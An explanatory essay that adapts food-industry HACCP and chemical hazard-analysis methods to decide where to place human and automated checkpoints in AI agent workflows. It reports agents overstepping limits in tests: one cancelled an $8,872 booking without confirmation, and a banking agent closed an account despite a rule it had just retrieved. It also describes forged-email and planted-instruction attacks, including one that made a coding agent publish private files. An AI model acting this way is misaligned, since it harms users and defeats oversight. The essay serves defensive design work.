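# Choosing where to put oversight checkpoints in AI agent workflows with critical control point methods

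## Agent workflows, checkpoints and the engineering methods behind this approach

Hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) is the food industry's method for finding the steps in a production process where control is essential. Plant operators list what could make the food dangerous, work out which steps must control each danger, and measure those steps closely while leaving most others to ordinary good practice. Chemical engineers have a related family of methods called process hazard analysis. Both come from factories, but a company that gives office work to an AI agent faces a similar problem. The work has many steps, any of them could go wrong, and there are not enough people to watch them all.

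### Agents, steps and checkpoints

An agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools over many steps. A tool is any function that the surrounding software lets the model use, such as searching a mailbox or editing a database record. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic loop in which the model receives a view of the current state, decides on an action, carries it out through a tool, observes the result and updates its plan. The loop repeats until the model finishes the task or reaches a limit the developers have set on steps, cost or time.

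A workflow is the series of steps that takes a task from its trigger to its end. In each step, the agent reads, decides, changes or sends something, usually through one tool call or handover. Oversight is pressing because agents can change and send things. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a research agenda known as the Singapore Consensus, distinguish agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act directly on the systems they connect to. If a chatbot misreads an invoice, it produces a wrong sentence, but an agent that makes the same mistake may pay the wrong company.

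Consider an invented agent that pays a company's supplier invoices, 10,000 of them a month. For each invoice it goes through seven steps:

1. Read the email that brought the invoice.
2. Extract the invoice fields, such as the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account.
3. Match the invoice to a purchase order, the company's own record of what it agreed to buy.
4. Update the supplier record, including the bank account.
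5. Prepare the payment.
6. Release the payment.
7. Email a confirmation to the supplier.

The first three steps involve only reading and deciding. Step 4 changes a record that every later payment to that supplier depends on, and the money is paid out at step 6.

A hazard is a specific condition that can lead to harm, stated with its cause. An example is "The supplier record holds a criminal's bank account because the agent acted on a forged email." Someone could look for this condition and address its cause. "Payment fraud" is too vague to be a hazard because it specifies neither.

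A checkpoint is a place in the workflow where a person or a program examines the work and can stop it. Some checkpoints block a step, as when a program refuses any payment larger than the purchase order allows. Others hold the step until a person approves it. Lighter checkpoints log the step and let it through, or send a sample of cases, perhaps one in fifty, to a reviewer. Logging and after-the-fact sampling rarely catch a problem in time to fix the current case, but someone can read the results and halt later cases. Zhou and colleagues find three common arrangements for human oversight in deployed agents: approval before a consequential action, review afterwards, and triggers that let the agent run freely until it meets something risky, such as sensitive data or an irreversible action.

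### The trouble with checking everything

An agent that takes seven steps for each of 10,000 invoices a month takes 70,000 steps. If a reviewer needs one minute per step, reviewing them all takes about 1,170 hours a month, which is full-time work for seven people. With that much review, the company would gain little from having an agent pay the invoices instead of people.

Automated checks are much cheaper than human review, but they stop some good cases along with bad ones. Suppose each of the seven steps has an automated check that wrongly stops 1% of acceptable cases, independently of the others. Then 1 − 0.99⁷, or 6.8%, of faultless invoices are stopped at least once, so a person has to review nearly 680 faultless invoices a month. People who face many needless alerts also tend to start approving without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue.

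Even unlimited reviewers could miss some errors, because many checks confirm only that the agent did the step correctly with the information it had. For example, a forged email might ask for payment into a new account and quote a real purchase order. The agent could extract the account number correctly, match the order, and update the supplier record to agree with the email. Four reviewers in a row could pass this work, since repeating checks that all rely on the same forged email adds little protection. A different kind of check would catch the fraud, such as phoning the supplier on a number the company had before the email came.

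The problem is therefore to decide which steps in a workflow need a check, given limited attention, and whether a person or a program should do the checking. Some steps will need no check. Some hazards may be better handled outside the checkpoints. For example, an agent without permission to edit bank details cannot be tricked into editing them. In food safety, standing measures of this kind, which lower many hazards at once, are called prerequisite programmes. The usual example in a factory is cleaning.

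In HACCP, a team takes each significant hazard in turn and identifies the step where control is essential, regardless of how much effort control takes there compared with other steps. Another option is to treat placement as an optimisation and choose the set of checks that prevents the most harm per hour of review.

### From astronaut food to the food industry

*Happy 50th Birthday to HACCP* (Stier and Sperber, 2009) traces HACCP to work on food for space flight in 1959, when the American food company Pillsbury joined NASA and the US Army laboratories in Natick, Massachusetts, as a contractor. Paul Lachance of NASA set strict limits on microbes in the food, and the microbiologist Howard Bauman led the work at Pillsbury. Quality control at the time meant testing the finished product, and a laboratory test for bacteria uses up the sample. To be sure that the food was safe, the makers had to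 test so much of it that little remained to eat. Lachance describes the waste slightly differently in NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone*. He recalls that in the early days of the Gemini flights, his team tested end products thoroughly and destroyed batch after batch when it found irregularities. In both accounts, a lot of food was lost because problems that arose earlier were tested for at the end.

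The alternative came from weapons and spacecraft engineering. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask how each part of a system could fail and trace what that failure would do to the whole. The US military used it to study the reliability of weapons. From 1963 the Apollo Program Office issued all its contractors reliability guidelines partly modeled on FMEA and written mainly for hardware. According to NASA, the agency also considered food critical to the mission, and Lachance and Bauman applied spacecraft standards to meals. Stier and Sperber trace the idea of a critical control point to NASA's engineering management and, before that, apparently to munitions makers who wanted shells that went off reliably. Bauman (1992), in *Introduction to HACCP*, also credits a US Air Force group with a part in the work.

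FMEA typically starts from a component and the ways it can fail, while HACCP, which borrowed from FMEA, follows a product through the steps of making it. That is why HACCP looks usable for agents, whose work is also a series of steps with something passed from one to the next.

Pillsbury soon had reason to use the system for its own consumer products, after glass was found in its farina, a cereal that many parents fed to infants. The company presented HACCP at a national conference on food protection in 1971. That summer two people died of botulism from canned soup, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked Pillsbury to train its inspectors. The 1972 training course appears to be the first published use of the name HACCP.

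The early system had only three principles: analyse the hazards, determine the critical control points, and monitor them. Pillsbury added critical limits and corrective actions after some experience running the system, and expert committees added verification and record-keeping in the 1990s. Knowing where to look turned out not to be enough without agreement on what counts as a failure and what to do about one. The work was also laborious. Bauman wrote in 1987 that the better system required a separate hazard analysis for each product and each production line.

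### The arithmetic of testing finished output

NASA's complaint about wasted food does not carry over to invoices, because reading a payment record does not destroy it. The statistics do carry over. Suppose that a share *p* of all units is defective and an inspector draws *n* units at random. As Zwietering (2020), in *Microbiological Testing and Performance of Sampling Plans*, sets out, the chance that the inspector finds no defect at all is

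(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 0.1% of units are defective, the chance that a sample of 60 contains no defective units is 0.999⁶⁰, or 0.94, so the sample finds a defect about 6% of the time. *Microbial Testing of Fresh Produce* (Food Safety News, 2014) gives the same figure for vegetables and fruit. The FDA's *Bacteriological Analytical Manual* calls for 60 units per lot even in its strictest class of *Salmonella* testing, which covers ready-to-eat food for infants, the aged and the infirm (Andrews and Hammack, 2022).

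| Share of units defective | Chance that a sample of 60 finds at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 26% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

These figures are for lots much larger than the sample and assume the test never misses a defective unit. If units are sampled randomly, the figures apply even when contamination is spread unevenly through the lot. Zwietering lists the belief that it must be spread evenly as a common misunderstanding.

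A second example shows how a run of clean tests can give false reassurance. Zwietering (2025) imagines a factory that makes 100,000 chocolate bars a day, of which one in 10,000 contains *Salmonella*. The factory tests five bars a day and gets a positive result once every five and a half years on average. It also ships about ten contaminated bars a day. If each has a 1-in-400 chance of making someone ill, they cause about nine illnesses a year.

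The invoice agent would be in much the same position. If 0.1% of its 10,000 monthly payments are wrong, it makes ten wrong payments a month. An auditor who reviews 60 finished payments each month would take 17 months on average to find the first wrong one, and by then about 170 would have gone out. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one in a given month, the auditor would need to review roughly 2,600 payments. Finding one also helps less here than in food testing. Under the FDA's plan, a single confirmed positive is enough to condemn the entire lot, whereas an auditor who finds one wrong payment still has nine others to find. Even with 2,600 reviews a month, the auditor would catch only two or three of the ten.

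Nobody can prove that a pathogen is absent from a lot without testing the whole lot, Jenny Scott of the FDA told a symposium on microbiological testing (*Proceedings of 2019 IFSH FRI Joint Symposium*, 2020). NACMCF, a US government advisory committee on food microbiology, says in its *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997) that microbiological testing is seldom effective for monitoring a critical control point, because the results arrive too late. The committee prefers physical and chemical measurements and visual observation. For the invoice agent, an audit at the end of the month would also come too late, because the money would already have left.

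Sampling finished output is still a decent way to notice that a process has broken badly, though it is a poor way to catch individual rare errors. As the top row of the table shows, if a software update caused the agent to process 5% of invoices incorrectly, a sample of 60 would very probably reveal the problem. NACMCF likewise keeps a role for microbiological criteria in verifying that the overall system works.

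### The seven principles, and process hazard analysis

The international reference text for HACCP is Codex Alimentarius' *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (1969), here in its 2022 revision. Its seven principles are, in short form:

1. Analyse the hazards and identify control measures, meaning actions that prevent or remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level.
2. Determine the critical control points (CCPs), the steps at which a control measure is essential to deal with a significant hazard.
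3. Set critical limits, the measurable or observable values that separate acceptable from unacceptable at each CCP.
4. Monitor each CCP by scheduled measurement, to see whether it meets its critical limit.
5. Decide in advance on corrective actions, for both the process and the affected output, when a CCP misses its limit.
6. Validate the plan before use, with evidence that it can control the hazards, and verify during use that people follow it and that it works.
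7. Keep records of all this.

Milk pasteurisation is an example. Harmful bacteria in raw milk are the hazard, and heating is the control measure. The heating step is a CCP because no later step in the dairy kills the bacteria. A common critical limit is 72 °C for 15 seconds. The dairy monitors temperature and flow continuously, and the usual corrective action is for a valve to send underheated milk back to be heated again. The dairy doesn't have to look for bacteria in the cartons, because it can measure the heating immediately and has earlier evidence that this much heat is enough.

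Codex Alimentarius defines two of the terms narrowly. A hazard is something biological, chemical or physical in food that could harm health, so office work needs the wider definition given above. A significant hazard is one reasonably likely to occur at an unacceptable level without control, and for which control is essential. Most of the hazards a team thinks of in the first hour will not be significant. Codex Alimentarius leaves lesser hazards to prerequisite programmes, and states that HACCP will not be effective in a business without those programmes already in place.

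Process hazard analysis (PHA) is the chemical industry's counterpart to HACCP's first principle. A team that typically includes designers, operators and maintenance staff works through the process one section at a time. For each section, the team asks what could go wrong, what would cause it, what would follow, and which safeguards already exist. Where the safeguards look too weak, the team recommends more. Methods for organising the questions include HAZOP, which uses a fixed list of guide words, and the newer STPA, in which the team looks for commands that are unsafe in context. Both PHA and HACCP are useful for agents, because PHA concentrates on discovering hazards, with considerable attention to unusual combinations of events, while HACCP offers more on setting limits, measuring against them, and acting when a measurement is bad.

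### What the method assumes

Anyone who uses HACCP to place checkpoints in an agent's workflow takes six things for granted:

1. The team knows the steps. It can draw the workflow before the agent runs, and the agent will follow the drawing.
2. The team can list the hazards in advance, each with its cause.
3. For each significant hazard, there is some step that can control it.
4. A measurable limit shows whether that step has controlled the hazard.
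5. Someone, or some program, sees a deviation in time to act on it.
6. Someone independent of the people who run the system confirms that it works.

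## Drawing the workflow and finding hazards step by step

Codex Alimentarius sets out the HACCP method in twelve steps. The first five are preparation and the sixth is the hazard analysis, and the team completes all six before deciding where to put any control. Most of this work applies to an office agent once the food terms are replaced. The flow diagram is harder to adapt because an agent, unlike a production line, can choose its own path.

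### Preparing the study

The team should come from several disciplines, such as production, maintenance, quality control and cleaning. It begins by deciding which products and processes the study will cover. For the invoice agent, the team might include the engineer who connected the tools, someone from security, and a clerk who used to pay the invoices by hand. The clerk is easy to leave out but probably knows the most about how invoices go wrong.

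Next, the team describes the product, including its ingredients, processing, packaging, storage and distribution. The invoice agent's main product is a payment, but it also produces an altered supplier record and an email sent outside the company.

The team then writes down how people will use the product, including any unintended use it knows about. Codex Alimentarius gives the example of a soup mix. The maker expects people to add water and cook it, but many stir it uncooked into a dip for chips, so a study that relied on cooking to kill bacteria would be wrong for those people. Similarly, the agent updates the supplier record to pay one invoice, but staff elsewhere may copy bank details from it, assuming someone has verified them.

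The flow diagram covers every step in making the product and marks where ingredients enter, where outside contractors do part of the work, where waste leaves, and where rework rejoins the line. The seven-step list for the invoice agent lacks most of this. A fuller diagram might show an outside service that turns scanned invoices into text, and a loop for invoices that don't match an order and come back after a clerk corrects them. If a corrected invoice rejoins the workflow after the matching step, nobody compares the corrected amount with the order.

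Finally, someone who knows the operation takes the diagram to the plant, compares it with what people actually do during all stages and hours of operation, and corrects it. The night shift may work differently, as an accounts department probably does on the last day of the financial year.

### The hazard worksheet

With the diagram confirmed, the team goes through it step by step and lists the hazards that each step introduces, controls or makes worse. Each entry has to be specific and give a cause. "Metal fragments from chopping blades that broke" is the sort of entry Codex Alimentarius wants. The worksheet also records whether the HACCP plan must deal with the hazard, why, and which measures could control it. Four rows for the invoice agent might look like this:

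| Step | Hazard and cause | Significant? | Reason | Possible control measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Extract the fields | The amount is 100 times too high because the agent misread a decimal comma | Yes | Foreign invoices are common and the loss is large | Compare the amount with the purchase order |
| 4. Update the supplier record | The record holds a criminal's bank account because the agent acted on a forged email | Yes | Criminals send such emails, and the money is hard to recover | Phone the supplier on a number already on file |
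| 6. Release the payment | The company pays twice because the supplier sent a reminder with a fresh copy of the invoice | Yes | Reminders are common | Search past payments for the invoice number |
| 7. Email a confirmation | The greeting has the wrong name because the contact has left | No | Likely, but nearly harmless | Ordinary upkeep of records |

To decide whether a hazard is significant, the team weighs how likely it is without control and how severe the harm would be. Suppose a company has phoned suppliers about every change of bank account for five years and has never paid a criminal. The team should estimate how often the company would pay one without the calls. If 1% of 10,000 monthly invoices ask for payment into a new account, and one in 200 of those requests comes from a criminal, that would happen about once every two months. A team that judged likelihood from the five-year record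 would conclude that forged emails are not a significant hazard, and might drop the calls that had prevented the losses.

Prerequisite programmes, such as denying the agent permission to edit bank details, do count in this estimate.

Small businesses may work with groups of hazards instead of individual ones, but Codex Alimentarius warns that controls can differ within a group. Bacteria that form spores, for example, need different controls from bacteria that do not. "Wrong payment" would be a bad group for the same reason, because a search of past payments catches duplicates but not forged emails.

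### What counts as a flow diagram for an agent

All of this requires a diagram. If the agent decides at each turn which tool to call next, the team could draw a fixed graph and make the agent follow it, reconstruct a graph from logs of past runs, or leave out the order of steps and list the tools and the data that can pass between them.

A fixed graph is closest to a factory. Ordinary code determines the order of the steps, and the model only makes decisions inside them, such as which number on the invoice is the total. In *TraceCompiler*, El Yadouni and Li (2026) generated such graphs from logged agent runs. One task was to request money through the payment app Venmo. Three logged runs used 34 tool calls in total, about half of them to look up documentation, and the compiled workflow needed 11. To test it on new cases, they gave the workflow only the ways of finding a recipient that appeared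 in two of the runs, tried it on the third, and repeated this for each run. It passed 15 of 21 checks. All six failures came from the one run whose recipient was in the phone's contacts but not in the Venmo friend list. The workflow had no branch for that case, so it stopped and escalated without requesting any money.

That is a good way to fail, though three runs of one task are little evidence of how often it would happen. A fixed graph leaves out whatever its makers did not foresee, and a company that wanted an agent for its flexibility loses some of that flexibility. In another task, the logs did not show whether the agent was adding songs to a playlist or removing them. El Yadouni and Li's compiler stopped without producing a workflow, because the two actions are opposites and it treats both as irreversible.

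Reconstructing a graph from logs doesn't restrict what the agent can do. The technique comes from process mining, which recovers business processes from records of events. *Agentic AI Process Observability* (2025) used it to find where agents' behaviour varied.

*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws workflows from the outside, using conversations with customer-service agents and linking two activities whenever one directly followed the other. Its graph of an airline agent has 46 activities and 54 transitions.

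Such a graph is incomplete and can mislead. Tests that Lin and colleagues generated from the same conversations covered between 72% and 95% of the four agents' documented behaviours, so some behaviour never came up. The graph can also imply routes that no run took. If one run goes from A to B to C and another from D to B to E, the graph contains a path from A to E. The conversations don't show when a tool silently changes a refund amount, and for very open-ended agents the graph may stay sparse. In 3,350 travel dialogues, El Yadouni and Li found that only 58% of the links between consecutive calls were true dependencies, where the later call used something from the earlier one. They also point out that logs record the path an agent took but not the other paths that would have worked.

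Logs are a much better substitute for the site visit. A diagram based on the airline's policy would show a confirmation step before every cancellation. But in one of Lin and colleagues' tests, the agent cancelled an $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation, and the customer withdrew the request in the next message. In another, a banking agent closed a credit-card account while a replacement card was in transit, although its own search had just returned the rule against doing so. A team that never compared its diagram with real runs would rely on steps that the agent sometimes skips.

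The remaining option is to list tools and data flows. *AgentFlow* (2026) describes software that builds a graph of agents, tools, control flow and data flow from a program's code. An analyst can query the graph to check whether text from a prompt could reach a sensitive tool. For a small agent, a person can do this by hand. Suppose the invoice agent has three tools that read (the mailbox, the purchase orders and the supplier record) and four that act (update the record, prepare a payment, release it and send an email). If it can call any tool at any time, there are 7⁷, or 823,543, possible sequences of seven calls, but only twelve pairs of a reading tool and an acting tool. The forged email takes one of these twelve routes, from the mailbox to the supplier record.

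The list leaves out order, timing and quantity, so paying an invoice twice involves the same flows as paying it once. The list also overstates the danger, because anything the model reads can influence whatever it does afterwards, and most of those influences are harmless.

An agent's path can vary from run to run, so one drawing is not enough. A sensible team would use code to fix the order around steps that can't be undone, use the list of flows where the agent chooses its own path, and check both against logs, as a factory team checks its diagram against the plant.

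### HAZOP: guide words for one step

Because a diagram shows only where to look, the team can use HAZOP to help imagine what could go wrong there. Rausand's *HAZOP* (2005) traces the method to work at the chemical company ICI in 1963. The team picks one part of the plant, states what the designers intend to happen there, and combines a guide word with a parameter to get a deviation. For example, "no" and "flow" give "no flow", whose causes might include a blockage or a burst pipe. The team then proceeds as in any process hazard analysis.

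For a work procedure, the team applies the guide words to the intention of each step. The intention of step 4 in the invoice workflow is roughly to put a supplier's new account in its record before the next payment, if the supplier has really changed banks, and to change nothing else.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The agent leaves the old account in place | It treats a genuine notice as marketing | The payment goes to a closed account and bounces |
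| More | The agent changes three suppliers' records | Three suppliers have similar names | Two suppliers' money goes to the third |
| Less | The account number is one digit short | Software drops a leading zero | The bank rejects the payment |
| As well as | The agent also changes the supplier's phone number | The email has a new number in its signature | Later phone checks reach whoever wrote the email |
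| Part of | The agent changes the account number but not the bank code | They are in separate fields | The payment fails or reaches a stranger |
| Reverse | The agent restores an old account | It reads an earlier message quoted in the email | The payment goes to a closed account |
| Other than | The agent enters an account that the supplier does not own | The email is a forgery | The company pays a criminal |
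| Too early | The agent changes the account before anyone has confirmed it | Confirmation is a separate task | Payments in the meantime use an unconfirmed account |
| Too late | The agent changes the account after preparing the payment | The notice and the invoice arrive together | The payment uses the old account |

Most people would think of the forged email without guide words. The hazard in the "as well as" row is less obvious and more useful to find. Phoning the supplier on the number on file doesn't protect against a forged email if the agent also updates phone numbers from emails. The company can easily fix this by denying the agent permission to edit phone numbers.

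Applying nine guide words to each of seven steps produces 63 prompts, so the method is slow. Rausand recommends sessions of no more than two hours and a leader with no responsibility for the process. The pitfalls include a few people dominating the discussion and designers defending their own design. HAZOP teams also miss scenarios, because a guide word helps only if someone in the room knows enough to complete the sentence.

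### STPA: commands that are unsafe in context

HAZOP looks for departures from what the designers intended. STPA also covers cases where everything works as intended and the result is still harmful. The analyst draws the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback, and then asks when each command would be unsafe. According to the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a command can be unsafe in four ways. Its main example is an aircraft's automatic brakes:

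| Kind of unsafe control action | Aircraft brakes | Invoice agent, releasing a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving the command leads to a hazard | No braking after landing | The agent does not pay a valid invoice by its due date |
| Giving the command leads to a hazard | Braking during a normal takeoff | The agent pays while the supplier record holds a criminal's account |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | Braking too late after touchdown | The agent pays before anyone has confirmed a new account |
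| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | Braking stops before the aircraft has slowed enough | A recurring payment continues after the contract has ended |

The last kind applies only to commands with a duration. A single payment has none, which is why the example is a recurring one.

A full entry has five parts: the controller, the kind of unsafe action, the command, the context and the hazard it leads to. Engineers would never include a command that was always unsafe, so the context has to state when it is unsafe. The *STPA Handbook* requires the context to describe the real state of the world, not what the controller believes it to be. "The agent pays while the record holds a criminal's account" describes the context correctly. "The agent pays because it wrongly takes the account to be genuine" mixes in a cause, which belongs to a later stage of the analysis. The distinction matters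 for checkpoints because a check that only compares the payment with the supplier record will always pass the criminal's account.

The analyst turns each entry around to get a rule, such as "the agent must not release a payment to an account that nobody has confirmed." In the last stage, the analyst works out what could cause the unsafe command, or how a safe command could go wrong in transit. One common flaw is a controller that assumes its earlier command succeeded. An invoice agent could make the opposite mistake by assuming that a payment failed because the payment system is slow to reply. It then sends the command again, and the supplier gets paid twice.

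STPA deliberately considers the worst case and ignores likelihood. Analysts list an unsafe command even if a safeguard against it already exists, which makes the list longer but avoids the mistake of dropping the phone calls because they have worked. The *STPA Handbook* describes the four kinds of unsafe command as provably complete, but that claim covers only the categories. Analysts still have to think of the contexts in which a command would be unsafe, and those are unlimited.

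Software can make sure that nobody skips a box. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and kind, which a language model must fill or mark as not applicable with a reason. The invoice agent's four acting tools would give 16 slots. The entries can still be poor, though. Tetteh and colleagues warn that without guardrails such tools cite safety standards that do not exist and write rules as vague as "the system should be safe".

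*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to AI in a warning system for infections in premature babies, an automated insulin pump and image generators. It finds that the steps carry over but need adapting for opaque models, autonomous behaviour and complex outputs. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) argues that systems containing AI can be dangerous even when every component behaves as intended, and that many older methods may miss such risks.

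### The calendar agent

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of this. Its imagined agent resolves scheduling conflicts after each change to a user's calendar. The agent's three tools list events with their details, update an event, and send an email.

The user adds an appointment tomorrow from 12 to 1 for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. The agent finds a work meeting with Bob at 12 and offers to move it to 3. The user agrees. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleagues about the change. The email discloses the medical appointment.

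There is no attacker, and each step is reasonable. The agent has to read the calendar to find the conflict, and it has to tell people when a meeting moves. The workflow includes a human checkpoint, but the user approves only the new time, not the text of the email.

Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to find such hazards in advance. They start with the people whom the agent affects directly or indirectly, in this case the user and the other attendees. For each, they list what that person values and turn it into a loss. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss, and the attendees value timely communication, so late news of a change is another. They then look for behaviour that could cause each loss, decide which losses are serious enough to address, and write requirements. Here the requirements are that notification emails contain only essential event details, with nothing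 private unless the user explicitly allows it, and that the agent promptly notifies every other attendee of any change.

Software cannot enforce "essential" or "promptly", so the next stage is to make the requirements exact. The privacy requirement becomes a rule about information flow. The details of an event are private to everyone who is not attending it, anything derived from private information is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. The notification requirement becomes a rule about order, under which each update must be directly followed by one email to every attendee. The two rules are in tension, because forbidding all email after the agent has read the calendar would stop the notifications as well as the leak.

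The privacy rule depends on labels that let software identify private data. Doshi and colleagues propose adding them to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools, so that each tool declares what it can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust it. A separate program would intercept each tool call and apply the rules. Its responses would range from blocking the call automatically to asking the user.

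They tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic. Their model contains the tools, the messages between them, the labels and a formal definition of a leak. The Alloy software checks every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed size. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences that put private data in an outside email. It found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants.

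This result is stronger than a set of test runs because it covers every sequence within the bound, including ones nobody would think to try. But it applies only to a model of the agent, and it doesn't cover longer sequences or wrong labels. If a calendar service marked the medical appointment as public, for example, the rules would let it through. Doshi and colleagues leave it to future work to build the program that would intercept real tool calls, and to measure how many risky interactions the process covers and how often it would bother users. They also chose an example with a known leak, so it is little evidence of how many unknown leaks their process would find.

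### Hazards that no single step contains

The calendar leak is hard to spot on a worksheet organised by step, because reading the calendar and emailing a colleague about a meeting are each safe. Doshi and colleagues argue that the risks of agents come less from individual tool calls than from their combination. They cite a case in which planted instructions led a coding agent to read files in a private repository and then publish them in a public one.

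The worksheet can handle this better than it first appears. A hazard can enter at one step and be controlled at another, as bacteria arrive with raw milk and die in the pasteuriser. The entry for the calendar agent would go in the email row: "The message contains private details because the agent has read the whole calendar." To write it, the team has to ask what each step carries over from earlier steps. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) finds that agents' excessive disclosures often concentrate in places such as ticketing systems, notification channels and shared notes, which gives teams some reason to start with outgoing tools.

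Other combinations are harder to place. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) studies ordinary tasks in which no single tool result gives away a sensitive fact but several together do. A pharmacy receipt, a weekly gap in the calendar and a taxi destination might each be harmless but together reveal an illness. The leak still appears in the agent's reply, so a check can go there, but it has to recognise an inference. Labels may not help, because if software gives each conclusion the strictest label among its sources, a conclusion drawn from three facts labelled harmless is also labelled harmless.

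The combination can also span several runs. Suppose a criminal emails the invoice agent a new phone number for a supplier, and a week later sends new bank account details. A reviewer would probably approve the first change, which moves no money. When the second arrives, a clerk calls the number on file and the criminal confirms the account. A worksheet that covers one invoice at a time has no row for this, so the team needs to add rows for records that persist after a run ends.

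At least one hazard may have no single step where a check would help. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) shows that a series of legitimate tool calls can reveal personal attributes of the user that the task never mentions, without a malicious tool or access to the conversation. Each call reveals only part of this information, so stopping any one of them would achieve little. The better remedies are prerequisite programmes, such as letting fewer people see the record of calls and giving the agent fewer tools.

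## How much a hazard analysis misses

A team that uses a worksheet to place checkpoints can only protect against the hazards it has written down. Chemical plants are a good place to test whether people can list hazards in advance. Since 1992, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has required plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals to carry out a process hazard analysis (PHA) and to repeat or revalidate it at least every five years. Plants have produced many thousands of these studies, and accidents have continued. After an accident, investigators can check what the team wrote in the old worksheets.

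A hazard can get past a PHA if the team never thinks of it, if the team judges it too unlikely or too mild to matter, or if the company never properly carries out the remedy the team recommends. Better guide words help a team think of more hazards, but they don't help get its recommendations carried out.

### What a study can be expected to find

Baybutt (2003), in *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents*, gives ten reasons why a competent team may miss an accident. Some involve gaps in the team's knowledge, which guide words cannot fill, and others involve attention. One standard handbook has a 46-page checklist, which no team could apply to every section of a plant without exhausting itself. A team that has just found one serious scenario tends to feel finished with that section and move on. It may also treat two similar pipelines as identical when only one of them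 has a relief valve.

Dividing the plant into sections also hides accidents with causes in more than one section. Even when someone describes such an accident, the rest of the team may persuade them to drop it. People tend to dismiss events they have never experienced and to tolerate those that did no harm last time, such as a reactor that occasionally runs too hot.

After that, the team has to think the hazard serious enough to recommend action, managers have to agree, and someone has to do the work before the accident happens.

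Baybutt concludes that an accident does not prove the study was bad, and that PHA is still the best tool available. This is fair, but the argument would excuse almost any study, and Baybutt does not estimate how much a good one misses. Baybutt worked for Primatech, which sells PHA consulting and training, and was writing partly in response to lawyers who blame PHA teams after accidents. Primatech's *Completeness of Scenario Identification in PHA* (2018) is less reassuring. It warns that studies may be "seriously deficient" because few people recognise how much the method, team behaviour and poor quality control limit them.

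*Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* (Taylor, 1981) examined how complete a risk analysis procedure was in practice, during the construction and operation of a chemical plant. Taylor requires analysts to know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated, which is more achievable than listing every hazard. For the invoice agent, the worksheet might include the line "Not studied: what the agent does when the bank's system is down."

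### Williams Geismar, 2001 to 2013

On 13 June 2013 a heat exchanger burst at the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, and the propane inside it exploded. Two employees died and 167 people reported injuries. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, traced the causes back 12 years in *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016).

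The exchanger was one of two "reboilers" that heated a distillation column. Hot water ran through tubes inside each reboiler and heated the propane around them. In the original design both reboilers ran all the time and were open to the column, so a relief valve at the top of the column protected them too. But the tubes slowly clogged, and cleaning them meant shutting down the column. In 2001 Williams installed valves so that one reboiler could run while the other was offline. Closing those valves also cut the offline reboiler off from the relief valve. If propane got into it and someone turned on the hot water, pressure would build with no outlet.

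Williams had a management of change process that should have caught this. Such a process requires a company to review each alteration for new hazards before making it, but Williams began the review in March 2001, when the plant was already running with the new valves. Each department ticked "yes", "no" or "n/a" on a form passed from desk to desk. According to the completed form, the valves did not need to be locked open, the existing operating procedures were adequate, and the change did not need a PHA. The existing procedure was a generic one from 1996, written for reboilers with the water and the process fluid the other way round. In a separate 21-question safety review before startup, the reviewers left blank the question about whether a PHA had been completed.

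The plant's regular process hazard analysis took place the same year. The team considered what would happen if someone closed the reboiler valves when they should be open, but listed only a minor process upset as the consequence. It also noticed that the new valves were missing from the plant's drawings and recommended adding them.

The 2006 team found the real hazard, that the reboilers might not have enough pressure relief, and recommended locking open at least one valve on each. The contractor leading the study mistakenly thought both reboilers ran at once. One was normally on standby, and locking its valve open would have let it fill with propane. Williams locked open a valve only on the running reboiler. In January 2010, the company's tracking system listed the recommendation as complete.

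In the meantime, an engineering firm had reviewed the plant's relief valves and found the same problem. One of its engineers emailed Williams about it in 2008. Williams created no new action item, because it expected the 2006 recommendation to deal with the hazard.

The 2011 team relied on the tracking system and recorded locked-open valves on both reboilers as an existing safeguard. It rated the chance of overpressure as "improbable". Nobody checked the valves themselves. The team noticed that the drawing did not show the locks and asked for an update. The employee who handled the request found that, according to the plant's list of locks, only the reboiler in service was supposed to have one, and added a note to the drawing saying so. The drawing now described the hazard accurately, and Williams marked this recommendation complete too.

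By June 2013 one reboiler had been on standby for 16 months. Liquid propane had got into it, perhaps through a valve that leaked or that someone had opened by mistake, and the reboiler had no instrument to detect it. One morning that month, the water flow through the other reboiler was dropping, and an operations supervisor went to find out why. The supervisor tried to discuss switching reboilers with the operations manager, who was unavailable, and then went back to the equipment. At 8:33 the supervisor probably opened the hot water valves on the standby reboiler, which exploded about three minutes later. Williams had no written procedure for this kind of troubleshooting and had not analysed its hazards, although clogged reboilers were a familiar problem.

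The 2011 study may have done more harm than having no study, because it listed an unfinished job as a safeguard. An accounts department could easily make the same mistake by copying "staff phone the supplier about every new account" from last year's worksheet without checking whether anyone still makes the calls.

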